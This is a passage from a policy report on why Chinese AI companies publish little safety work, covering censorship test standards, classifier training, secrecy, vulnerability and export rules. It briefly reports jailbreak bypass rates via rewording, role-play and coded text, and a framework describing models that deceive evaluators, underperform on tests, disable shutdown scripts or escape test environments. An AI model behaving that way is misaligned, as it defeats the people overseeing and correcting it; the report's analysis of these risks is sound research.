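| Training data | 4,000 items by hand, plus 10% of the data by software | – | 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |
| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords | Weekly | – |
| General test questions | 2,000 questions | Monthly | 90% of at least 1,000 sampled answers free of all 31 risks |
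| Questions the model must refuse | 500 questions | Monthly | At least 95% of 300 refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 500 questions | Monthly | No more than 5% of 300 refused |

A company can't pass by having its model refuse everything, because there are also questions the model must answer. These cover China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, as well as subjects such as gender and health. The model therefore has to discuss Chinese politics acceptably, which takes more training than a blanket refusal. Most of these numbers come from an appendix of reference methods, so companies may have some freedom to use other methods. CSET considers it unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter measures in such a competitive industry.

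### Political topics beside ordinary harms

Political content gets the most attention in these tests. The keyword list must have at least 200 entries for each risk under "core socialist values" and 100 for each kind of discrimination, with no minimum for other risks. The general test bank must have at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk, but only 20 on each of the others.

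A set of sample questions, apparently written by the standards committee, gives a better idea of what companies test. Colville, Yang and colleagues report in *Guided Intelligence* that the questions on terrorism and extremism include one about organising anonymous cross-border protests and one about morally provocative art. The questions on endangering people's health are mostly about false health information online, and none tests whether a model would give information that could facilitate suicide. The only question that mentions biological weapons asks how to accuse a country of developing them without specific evidence. Colville and colleagues think companies almost certainly have their own assessments that don't strictly follow the list.

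Alibaba's published safety classifier also has a political category. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that developers can download to screen users' requests and a chatbot's answers. "Politically Sensitive Topics" is one of its nine categories, alongside violence, self-harm, sexual content, copyright violations and non-violent crimes such as hacking. Alibaba defines the category narrowly, as deliberately creating or spreading false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. Many Western companies would object to some of that content too.

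The classifier seems to flag more than this definition covers. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of safety filters for Taiwanese users, examined 21 harmless requests that Qwen3Guard had marked as unsafe in its strict mode. Eighteen concerned politics, and many were general discussions of public figures. The sample is small and strict mode also flags borderline content, but these errors are hard to explain if the classifier had learned to flag only deliberate falsehoods.

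Alibaba was fairly open about how it trained Qwen3Guard. It used more than 1.19 million examples, some of them written by language models. For each category, the team chose relevant keywords and had a model write requests containing them. It also paired dangerous requests with similar-looking harmless ones, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the classifier wouldn't treat the word "make" as a warning sign. Its published example keywords were about explosives, including "TNT" and "C4". To do the same for politics, the team would have needed a list of sensitive political terms, which is more awkward to publish.

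### What a full safety report could reveal

Colville and colleagues note that Chinese companies don't release their security assessments, keyword lists or test questions. A full report on alignment training would draw on all of these.

Publishing details of censorship training could reveal which topics a model refuses, in much more detail than outsiders can learn by questioning it. A keyword list that staff update every week would be particularly sensitive, because anyone who compared versions could see which names and events had become a problem, and when. Colville and colleagues say that Doubao, Ernie and Qwen, the chatbots of ByteDance, Baidu and Alibaba, block answers about developing situations such as protests, so such a list could show what the authorities were worried about each week.

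A full report could also explain why the model refuses. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities. Between versions of each request, they changed only the cities and the government it named. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about a foreign democracy and 29% of those about an invented place. Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but directed the user to official channels when the petition was in China.

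The models were also more cautious about organising people than about expressing opinions, even in support of the government. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in its favour and 24% of requests to express a favourable view. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell whether this came from developers being cautious under vague rules, from safety training on other subjects, or from the original training data. The companies' instructions to annotators might settle the question, and might also show whether officials or company staff decided what the models should refuse.

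Failure rates would be awkward to publish for a different reason. A company can meet the standard with forbidden content in up to 10% of its sampled answers. If it published a pass rate of 93%, the public would learn that 7% of the answers broke the rules, and a breakdown by topic would show which topics were easiest to get forbidden answers on. A detailed account of successful jailbreaks would be worse, because Chinese users could follow it to get uncensored answers. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues found that automated rewording got round 74.5% of the Chinese models' initial refusals of English requests for help with authoritarian abuses, such as rigging elections and persecuting minorities. The same weakness therefore matters for ordinary safety as well.

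### Who could object

In China, the main critic would be the CAC, because companies need its permission to offer their chatbots to the public. It would have good reason to object to a published list of forbidden topics or ways to get around the restrictions, but this is an inference from its role. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, a newsletter account of visits to Chinese developers in May 2026, includes a second-hand remark that the CAC was taking a fairly hands-off approach so that the industry could develop. If so, companies may have more room to publish than the rules suggest, although they can't count on that lasting.

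Detailed evidence of political training could put off foreign customers and governments. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that banks and other regulated firms have hesitated to use models based on Chinese ones, partly because they fear that censorship could distort the output, such as a model's description of risks in the Chinese property sector. Cursor, an American coding company, drew criticism in March 2026 for building a product on one of Moonshot's models.

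American officials already regard censorship as a security problem. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, announced its evaluation of DeepSeek's models, it listed censorship among the shortcomings that might endanger developers, consumers and national security. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the American think tank CNAS, says the Communist Party treats Chinese AI systems as tools of political control. A company that published its annotation instructions would give CAISI and CNAS better evidence than they have now.

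A developer that wants customers in both markets therefore has a problem, because a high rate of political refusals may reassure the CAC but worry a foreign bank, and a low rate may do the opposite. The developer can avoid this problem by not publishing such figures, unless outsiders can produce them.

### Much of the secret is already out

China's rules for generative AI have been public for years. The current standard builds on SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which the committee posted on its website that February. Anyone who reads these documents can learn that Chinese chatbots must follow political rules, without needing a company's safety report.

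Researchers have also measured the results repeatedly. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models and found the Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's R1 on 646 sensitive topics. Through DeepSeek's programming interface, some questions produced only the error message "Content Exists Risk". *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) compared the subjects DeepSeek refused in English and Chinese. In English, questions about freedom of speech and liberalism in China were among those it refused most, while in Chinese it more often refused questions about persecuted intellectuals and suffering under communist rule.

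Some Chinese companies have talked publicly about political controls. The clearest example is Huawei, which worked with Zhejiang University to retrain DeepSeek's R1 on 1,000 of Huawei's own AI chips. Reuters reported in September 2025 that Huawei described the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, as "nearly 100 percent successful" at avoiding common harmful content, a category that combined politically sensitive content, toxic speech and incitement to illegal activities. Huawei also said that success fell to 40% when users disguised their requests with role-play, invented scenarios or coded text, and put the model's overall defence at 83%. DeepSeek does not appear to have been involved in the project.

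Huawei presented obedience to political rules as a selling point and published an unflattering failure rate. This is strong evidence that not every mention of censorship in a safety result is too sensitive to publish. But the combined score doesn't show how often the model failed on politics, and the announcement didn't include details that would help users get around the controls.

DeepSeek has published similar material. Nancy Yu, who tested Chinese chatbots for the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2024, found that the company's technical report mentioned safety data on "various sensitive topics" and a group of twenty people who wrote safety test cases. The later supplement on R1 included the text of the rules DeepSeek uses to screen for both weapons advice and breaches of local policy. Alibaba published Qwen3Guard with its political category included.

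The censorship argument can therefore explain why companies withhold keyword lists, annotators' instructions, full question banks and detailed political failure rates. It doesn't explain well why they would withhold an overall refusal rate or a general description of safety training, because companies have published both.

### Strictness differs between companies

If censorship were the main reason companies don't publish safety work, those with the tightest political controls should publish the least. This is hard to test because the ranking of companies by political control depends on what researchers measure. The table compares the refusals Liu and colleagues recorded in 2026 with the blocks Ablove and colleagues observed in March 2025, when they asked 80 questions in English and two forms of Chinese.

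| Company and chatbot | Refusals of requests about China, 2026 | Questions blocked out of 240, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Doubao | 98.6% | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 88 |
| Moonshot, Kimi | 84.7% | 117 |
| Alibaba, Qwen | 70.8% | 62 |
| Baidu | Not tested | 186 |

Doubao is the strictest by one measure and the least strict by the other. Liu and colleagues asked for help with political activity and counted both the model's refusals and the platform's blocks. Ablove and colleagues counted only blocks by filters outside the model, and many of their questions asked only for information. A company may also need fewer outside filters if its model refuses reliably. The models had changed between the two studies too, so neither column gives a general ranking.

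The language of the prompt also affects censorship. CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found that it agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. In Chinese it was about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Liu and colleagues found that models evaded 23% of political requests in Chinese without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English, so counting only refusals makes the models look more helpful in Chinese than they are.

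Lingua Sinica's writer had a different impression, that Zhipu and Moonshot were among the looser companies and that Alibaba and DeepSeek were closer to Party values. The writer suspected that company culture explained more of the difference than the regulator did, and noted that DeepSeek's models had become stricter after China's leaders endorsed the company. But when the China Media Project asked models about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes in 2025, Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 only praised government policy, while Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some programmes.

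DeepSeek was fairly strict in most of these comparisons, but it published a long safety supplement on R1. Alibaba's model refused least in the tests by Liu and colleagues, yet the Future of Life Institute found no mention of biological or cyber tests for Alibaba's flagship model. Two companies are too few to rule out a link between censorship and keeping safety work private, but these two don't support a strong one.

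### Could a company publish the frontier tests separately?

A dangerous-capability evaluation doesn't need to mention political content. For example, testers can give a model vulnerable software and check whether it can build a working attack. The result would be the same kind of evidence whether or not the model had been trained to avoid questions about Taiwan.

American and British evaluators have already published tests like this on Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on Zhipu's model, doesn't include a censorship test. CAISI had GLM-5.2 try to exploit known flaws in V8, the engine that runs programs inside Chrome. It also asked the model 30 openly malicious questions about cyberattacks and a set of sensitive biology questions, and tried to hijack it while it worked as an agent. GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious cyber questions but never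 refused during ten tasks that involved building an exploit. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

CAISI noted that Zhipu had reported no results on cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards for this model. Zhipu could have published results in all three areas without exposing any political training. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) likewise covers only cyber capabilities.

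Safeguards are harder to separate from censorship. A company can publish how often its model refuses questions about pathogens, because it can test the model on those questions alone. If it also explains how it trained those refusals, it may have to describe annotators and examples that served political purposes too. It could describe only the biological part, much as Alibaba used explosives as its example when explaining how it trained its classifier, but readers would learn less about the whole system.

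Even a capability test might touch on censorship in one way. To find out what a model can do at its worst, testers want a version that doesn't refuse. A Chinese company that removed the refusals might end up with a model that also answered political questions, and might not want to advertise it. This can't be much of an obstacle, though. Alibaba openly stated that it used a base model, one without the later training in how to behave, to write unsafe answers for Qwen3Guard because its finished models rarely produced them.

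Habits inside a company could be a bigger obstacle. If one department handles all *anquan* work, its managers may treat a biology test as carefully as a political question bank and release neither. That would explain why some safety work goes unpublished, but it would be the company's choice, and a manager could change it by approving the biology results separately.

Censorship therefore explains secrecy about alignment data fairly well, but secrecy about frontier risks only weakly. One developer whom Lingua Sinica's writer met was training AI agents and said the main difficulty was stopping them from hacking websites. The developer's team had written its own internal safety framework, drawing on work by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. Publishing a framework for keeping agents from hacking websites would reveal nothing about how the company censors its chatbot.

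## Do Chinese rules keep safety results confidential?

China's main public rules on AI services, state secrets, software flaws and technology exports contain no general ban on publishing frontier-risk evaluations. But they restrict some details an evaluation might include, such as how to exploit an unpatched flaw. Regulators can also give companies instructions that outsiders never see, so the public rules don't fully settle the question.

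A company may stay silent about its safety work even if no law forbids publication. It may report its results privately to a regulator and see no need to publish them, or it may publish nothing because no law requires it to. These reasons for silence have different implications for the invisible-work hypothesis. A company forbidden to publish could have done any amount of work. If the law required private reports, officials would at least have read some documents, but if it required nothing, the company might have done no work at all.

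### What the filing contains

Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must file a generative AI service with the CAC before opening it to the public. It applies through the CAC's office in its province and submits:

- a report on its safety assessment
- its agreement with users
- its rules for annotators
- its list of blocked keywords
- its bank of test questions

The company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside tester. Provincial officials then check the documents and test the model with their own questions, and the CAC's headquarters makes the final decision. Officials can also ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works.

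The public learns little more than that the service passed. The CAC publishes the names of the service and the company, the province, and the date and number of the filing. Qian analysed more than 6,000 of these records in *China's AI Landscape* and could work out who was building which models, where and when. But the CAC does not publish the assessment report or anything the officials found.

The 2023 rules require officials and outside assessors to protect commercial secrets they learn while reviewing a company's private filing. This duty doesn't apply to the company, so it could publish its own assessment after submitting it.

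It also deals mostly with content security. The 31 risks in the national standard don't explicitly include cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, so a company can complete its file without running any frontier tests. The benchmark that an MIIT institute began to build in July 2026 may not change this. Chen reports that it will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the standard, which suggests it uses the same list.

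The filing also comes too late to catch some frontier risks. According to Teng (2023), the drafters narrowed the 2023 rules to services open to the public, excluding research and development. So a company can train a model and let its own staff use it for months without filing anything.

A newer rule does apply to research. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes the final measures on ethics reviews that MIIT and nine other institutions issued in April 2026. Companies, universities and research institutes must set up committees that review AI projects before they go ahead, and some high-risk projects need a further review by experts. An earlier draft required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped this exception. The reviews will probably produce internal documents about risk that outsiders can't read.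 But the reviews don't have to include a dangerous-capability evaluation, and a committee can approve a project before there is a model to test.

### State secrets and work secrets

China revised its State Secrets Law in February 2024, effective that May. A state secret is information that concerns national security and interests, that the authorities have classified through a legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a limited time. The law covers science and technology, among other fields. It bans publishing state secrets, and leaking one can be a crime, but a company's test of its own commercial model doesn't become a state secret just because the result is alarming.

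A safety test result could become a state secret if the company ran the test for the military or an intelligence agency. The secrecy authorities also decide doubtful cases, and some of the lists that define what is secret in particular fields are not public. A cautious lawyer may therefore be unable to rule out in advance that a result is secret, especially one about attacks on power grids or government networks.

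The revision also added an article on "work secrets". These are matters that state bodies, and organisations that handle state secrets, produce or obtain in their official work. They are not state secrets but would have "certain adverse effects" if leaked. This wording could cover almost anything embarrassing, but the duty to protect work secrets falls on those bodies and organisations, and an ordinary AI company testing its own model is not doing official work.

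The article is more likely to matter when a company and a state body test a model together. The CAC could treat its test questions as work secrets, and CAICT could do the same with the results it publishes without naming a model. Either could ask a company to keep the material confidential, but the company could still run and publish a similar test with its own questions.

Chinese companies have published uncomfortable results since the revision took effect. DeepSeek reported that R1 resisted jailbreaks poorly without its filter, and Zhipu openly delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking skills. These cases make it hard to blame the State Secrets Law when even basic safety results are missing, though they don't show that every result is safe to publish.

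### Software flaws and the Log4j case

The strictest limits on publication are in the 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities, issued by the CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to an MIIT platform within two days, along with which versions it affects and how much damage it could do. MIIT shares the report with the police and CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team.

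The rules also limit what anyone who finds a flaw may publish:

- They may not publish the flaw before the maker offers a fix, unless they have assessed the need with the maker and reported to MIIT and the police.
- They may not publish tools made specifically to exploit flaws, or deliberately exaggerate the danger.
- They may not give unpublished flaws to foreign organisations or individuals, apart from the product's maker.
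- During major national events, they need permission from the Ministry of Public Security to publish.

These rules therefore combine a ban on some publications with a private reporting channel.

Alibaba Cloud's handling of a flaw in Log4j showed how seriously MIIT takes the private channel. Log4j is a free program that a huge number of applications use to record events. In November 2021 an Alibaba Cloud engineer discovered that an attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. On 24 November the engineer told the Apache Software Foundation, the American nonprofit that maintains Log4j, as security researchers normally do. MIIT learned of the flaw from another organisation on 9 December.

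MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud's partnership in its threat information sharing platform for six months. Alibaba Cloud said it had not recognised early on how serious the flaw was, and promised to improve its reporting.

The rules allowed Alibaba Cloud to tell Apache, because Apache made the software. It is less clear whether they required Alibaba Cloud to report the flaw to MIIT within two days. That deadline applies to companies that provide the affected product, while others who find a flaw are only encouraged to report it. Alibaba Cloud may also have counted as a provider if its own products contained Log4j. MIIT punished it by suspending a partnership, a penalty that depended on their relationship. A company that reads only the text of the rules could therefore underestimate what officials expect.

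The case gives companies more reason to report to officials early than to keep quiet in public. MIIT objected that it had heard too late, and the suspension would have been just as likely if Alibaba Cloud had published nothing.

### Are dangerous capabilities like software flaws?

On an ordinary reading, the 2021 rules don't require Zhipu to tell MIIT within two days that a new model is good at hacking, and they don't forbid it from saying so publicly. The rules cover software flaws, which are mistakes in a particular product that its maker can repair. A short period of secrecy protects users until they install the repair. A model's ability to write attack code isn't such a mistake, and no update will remove it from copies that people have already downloaded.

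The rules matter more when an evaluation finds real flaws. Suppose the engineer at Lanting, the invented start-up, has the company's new model search common server software, and it finds four unknown flaws. Lanting may tell the software's makers but may not publish the details until fixes are available. It may not publish a working attack tool either. It could still report the facts a reader would need to judge the risk: that the model found four new flaws, how long the search took and what safeguards the company added in response.

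How the rules apply to jailbreaks is less clear. A prompt that gets round a chatbot's restrictions could count as a flaw in the company's product, and the rules, read broadly, might require a report to MIIT within two days. MIIT's vulnerability database already covers some AI software. According to Concordia AI, the database carried a warning in February 2026 about certain versions of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. Researchers from CAICT and two universities later published a flaw in OpenClaw together with a patch, so official interest in AI software doesn't prevent all publication.

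The analogy can therefore explain why a company withholds attack code, unrepaired flaws and perhaps working jailbreaks, much of which a responsible Western company would withhold too. It can't explain why a company hasn't published a framework or results on biology questions or deception.

### The export-control draft

China's commerce and science ministries published a draft on 16 October 2026 that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November. Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. They must name the recipient, destination, technology, intended use and expected price.

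The draft would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26, which companies could export with a licence. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) reports that a model would fall under the restrictions if it was trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable. The draft would also restrict models trained on "important data" and prohibit the export of those trained on "core data", two categories in China's data-security rules.

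Two of the listed technologies are close to frontier-safety work. According to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, the draft would prohibit the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict the export of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. The ministry's spokesperson said the controls on malicious code were meant to protect infrastructure and keep AI under human control. A team testing a model's hacking skills might build tools that write malicious code and find flaws, so it might need permission to share them abroad, or be unable to share them at all. Sharing a test score, such as Zhipu's on CyberGym, is different because a score doesn't give anyone the means to find a flaw.

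The draft treats different ways of sharing a restricted model differently:

| What the company does | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers the model through an app, a website or a programming interface | No export control |
| Has already released it as open source | No export control |
| Releases it as open source later | Automatic licence |
| Runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
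| Installs it on other servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

An automatic licence should cause little delay. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an article from the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement.

The exemption for public technology may give companies a reason to publish. 荣 notes that Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 exceeds the limit of two trillion parameters and can't use the exemption because it is a closed model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the global top ten, but the new controls would hardly affect it because its weights are already public. Academic papers also count as public technology. If a company had published its method for finding flaws with AI, it could share that method freely with a foreign laboratory, but it might need a licence to share a similar method it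 had kept private.

This advantage is limited because a published paper puts a method in the public domain, but not the unpublished model or code behind it. The exemption applies to technology that is *already* public, so its effect on new papers is less clear. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that future open-source releases can get automatic licences. A paper that describes a restricted method without releasing any code might not qualify as an open-source release, and a paper on generating malicious code might fall under the prohibition.

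The draft could discourage private cooperation more than it discourages publication. If a Chinese company wanted a foreign institute to test an unreleased model, sending the weights could require a licence, but giving the institute access through a programming interface would not. Testers can learn a lot through such an interface, but some tests need the weights, such as those that measure how easily further training could remove the model's safeguards.

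None of this explains the small number of results in the SemiAnalysis count, because all 857 models came out before the draft. At most, the export controls could affect what companies publish from now on.

### What Governance Framework 3.0 recommends

Chinese officials have also issued guidance that deals directly with frontier risks. *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), an announcement from the CAC's social media account, 网信中国, reports that TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance. Specialist institutions, research institutes and companies helped write the framework.

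TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. It mentions reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, did worse on purpose when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment and entered real systems. It also warns that models could improve themselves faster than people can predict or control.

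In the framework, TC260 also lists as a risk of closed models that their makers design the safeguards alone, under rules that are unclear and hard for outsiders to audit. TC260 would be unlikely to criticise this if Chinese policy were to keep all safety work confidential.

The main recommendation for developers is to build safety into every stage of a product's life, from design to retirement. Companies should also have internal rules and emergency procedures for finding and handling problems. 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from state television, quotes Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write the framework. Li describes a system where companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators re-check some of them. All of these checks could take place without anyone publishing the results.

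The system also seems unfinished. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, says that China still needs regular professional tests to detect poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. This suggests that not every large developer is already sending regulators thorough results in these areas.

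Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explains in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework is non-binding guidance, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. A company therefore doesn't break the law merely by failing to follow it, but would be unwise to ignore it. TC260's practice guides have a similar status, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes them as practical guidance, not binding regulation.

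Binding rules on frontier risk may take a while. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on the framework's previous version, says the CAC did not hurry to issue more binding rules after those on generative AI, and kept its influence through TC260's annual updates. The AI article added to China's Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 sets out what the government will do, such as support research and improve risk monitoring, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Three groups of legal scholars have drafted general AI laws, but two state media articles in April 2026 argued against passing one soon, partly because it would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology.

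### Duties to disclose abroad

California, New York and the European Union do require developers of the most capable models to disclose some of their safety work. The table compares these duties with the Chinese filing.

| Law | What the developer must publish | What it gives the authorities privately |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Its safety framework, and a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment for each new frontier model | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use |
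| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Its safety framework | Reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training content | Evaluation records on request, and reports of serious incidents |
| China's filing | No safety results | Its content-security assessment, keywords and test questions |

California's SB 53 makes it hardest for a company to stay silent. Its publication duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. They can redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. A company covered by the law can therefore keep sensitive results private without hiding that it did the assessment.

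China's export-control draft sets its threshold at the same number of calculations as California's rule, but it would require developers to get permission for certain exports rather than tell the public about risks.

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose models pose systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks and keep records for the European Commission's AI Office, but it doesn't generally make them publish the results. So China is not alone in letting companies report to a regulator privately. The main difference is that European law requires evaluations of severe risks, while a Chinese filing can be complete without such an evaluation.

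*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that China's leaders could make their calls for international cooperation more credible by adopting domestic rules at least as strong as SB 53. Such rules would also help to test whether Chinese companies are doing safety work they don't publish, because a company with a large hidden programme could publish a summary of it much sooner than one that had to start the work.

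### Where vague rules could still deter a company

Rules can discourage publication without forbidding it. The people who approve a safety report may gain little from it, while a mistake could get the company into trouble with an agency whose permission it needs. This fear is reasonable, since MIIT punished Alibaba Cloud in the Log4j case even though it wasn't clear that the company had broken the rules.

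The export draft adds some uncertainty. A safety report that describes a model's training data could reveal that the company used "important data", and using such data would restrict the model's export. The draft would also let the commerce ministry require registration in further cases it announces later. According to 玉渊谭天, companies now care more about whether they will get clearer instructions on how to apply the draft. Two lawyers who took part in discussions of the draft said the published version reflected many of the companies' suggestions, so developers have some opportunity to ask for clearer limits.

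Legal caution is a good explanation for why a company would withhold cyber evaluations that reveal real flaws, or tests it ran with a state body. It doesn't explain well why a company would withhold how often its model refuses dangerous biology questions, or which results would make it delay a release. We don't know whether legal caution influenced DeepSeek's decision to keep its frontier tests private, because DeepSeek did not comment on them.

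## Does talking about danger bring trouble from governments?

Neither the Chinese nor the American government is publicly known to have punished a Chinese AI company for publishing a safety result, but companies may still fear it. They need permission from Chinese officials to stay in business, and may fear losing it if they call their own models dangerous. The same admission could give American officials an argument for banning their products or cutting off their supply of chips.

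### What experts said about caution at home

The most direct expert account dates from September 2025, when news broke that DeepSeek was keeping its frontier tests private. Chang and Hsiao report that, according to experts, Beijing is watching for threats from AI applications, so Chinese companies stay discreet to avoid damaging market confidence. They name only one expert on this point, Sarah Sun, executive director of the Singapore nonprofit AI Governance Exchange. Sun pointed out that American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish risk assessments, partly because this helps them raise money. According to the article, Chinese companies tend to avoid publicising risks because a model that looks risky has trouble winning acceptance from regulators and investors.

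This evidence is weaker than it may sound. Chang and Hsiao only paraphrase Sun, and it isn't clear whether the remark about regulators and investors is Sun's or their own. The remark is an informed opinion about incentives, and nobody in the article describes an official telling a company to keep quiet or a company that suffered for speaking.

Fear of looking risky to governments also explains only part of the silence. It gives companies a reason to hide bad results, but a company whose tests found nothing alarming would have a reason to publish them. If this fear were the main cause, we would expect many reassuring published results and few worrying ones. Companies publish few of either, and DeepSeek published a very unflattering result about how easily users could jailbreak R1 without its filter. A company might still hold back good results because, once it had published some, readers would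 notice if it published nothing about the next model.

### Political content is the nearer threat

According to SCSP, the most immediate constraint on a Chinese developer is usually the risk of breaking a rule, especially one on politically sensitive content, and jeopardising its future business. Such violations are easy to find and punish. If a chatbot insults a Chinese leader, any user can take a screenshot on launch day, and the CAC can apply an existing rule and withhold the company's filing. But if a model helps someone plan a cyberattack, the attack may never happen, and if it does, the victim may never learn which model the attacker used.

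Suppose that in the week before its launch, Lanting, the invented start-up, learns from two internal reports that its chatbot gives a forbidden answer in one political conversation out of 200, and that its model can sometimes break into a server. Lanting could lose its approval next week because of the first problem. The filing does not cover the second, so the chief executive can put it off without breaking any rule. SCSP concludes that real companies similarly find it hard to prioritise distant catastrophic risks when their political and commercial survival is already at stake.

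Political pressure may lead a company to hide its frontier tests, as the invisible-work hypothesis suggests. But it also gives the company a reason to run few of them and spend its staff and computing time on content security instead, which weakens the hypothesis.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, showed the same priorities in his September 2026 essay in *Cybersecurity Magazine*, a journal affiliated with the CAC. SCSP calls the essay an unusually comprehensive public account from China's security apparatus. Chen ranked political security first and warned that a convincing fake video or recording of a senior leader could spread quickly and trigger unrest. He called for stronger Party leadership, tighter governance of data and online information, better monitoring of risks, and more home-grown technology, but he didn't propose slowing development.

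In Chen's leading example, the danger comes from hostile people who use AI, while much frontier-safety work deals with what a model might do or make possible by itself. The essay makes clear that the ministry cares a great deal about synthetic video, but a company couldn't tell from it how the ministry would react to a report that the company's own model had tried to copy itself to another machine.

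Other parts of the government want AI to spread quickly. SCSP describes the main tension in Chinese policy as between control and speed, and cites the "AI+" initiative of the State Council, China's cabinet. The initiative aims for adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A developer that publicly called its agents hard to control would cast doubt on a product that the government wants nearly everyone to use. It is reasonable to infer that officials would resent this.

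### The dispute over slowing down

In the autumn of 2026, talk of AI danger also became entangled with the rivalry between China and the United States. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the development of frontier models. He warned that without an agreed slowdown, large groups of AI agents might be able to seize control of the internet within a year, and perhaps within six months, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He wrote that pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China, but also that a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in grave danger.

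Amodei therefore combined the safety proposal with measures against China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he used the essay to ask Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him as expecting such measures to widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years. Two rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, endorsed the essay.

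Beijing responded within two days. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to curb China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

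Chinese experts questioned Amodei's motives too. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told the Global Times that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to exaggerate how powerful and dangerous AI is, because this raises their valuations and keeps competitors out. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open-source models.

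These critics mostly objected to the chip controls and to the person proposing them. The Global Times commentary conceded that rapid progress in AI has brought safety risks and a danger of losing control, and called this a problem for all of humanity. Liu also said people should take the long-term risks seriously.

But a Chinese company that published an alarming result that month would have risked sounding like Amodei. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports overwhelming support on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, two sites where Chinese technology workers gather, for an attack on Anthropic. Some users dismissed Amodei's warnings about major risks as alarmist. Chinese AI companies hire these workers, so their hostility could make managers more careful, although nobody has shown that a company withheld a result for this reason.

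The dispute can explain very little of the gap in the published record. The SemiAnalysis count of 857 models ends on 15 September 2026, three days after the essay, so almost all of the models came out before the essay did.

### Quiet founders and a careful researcher

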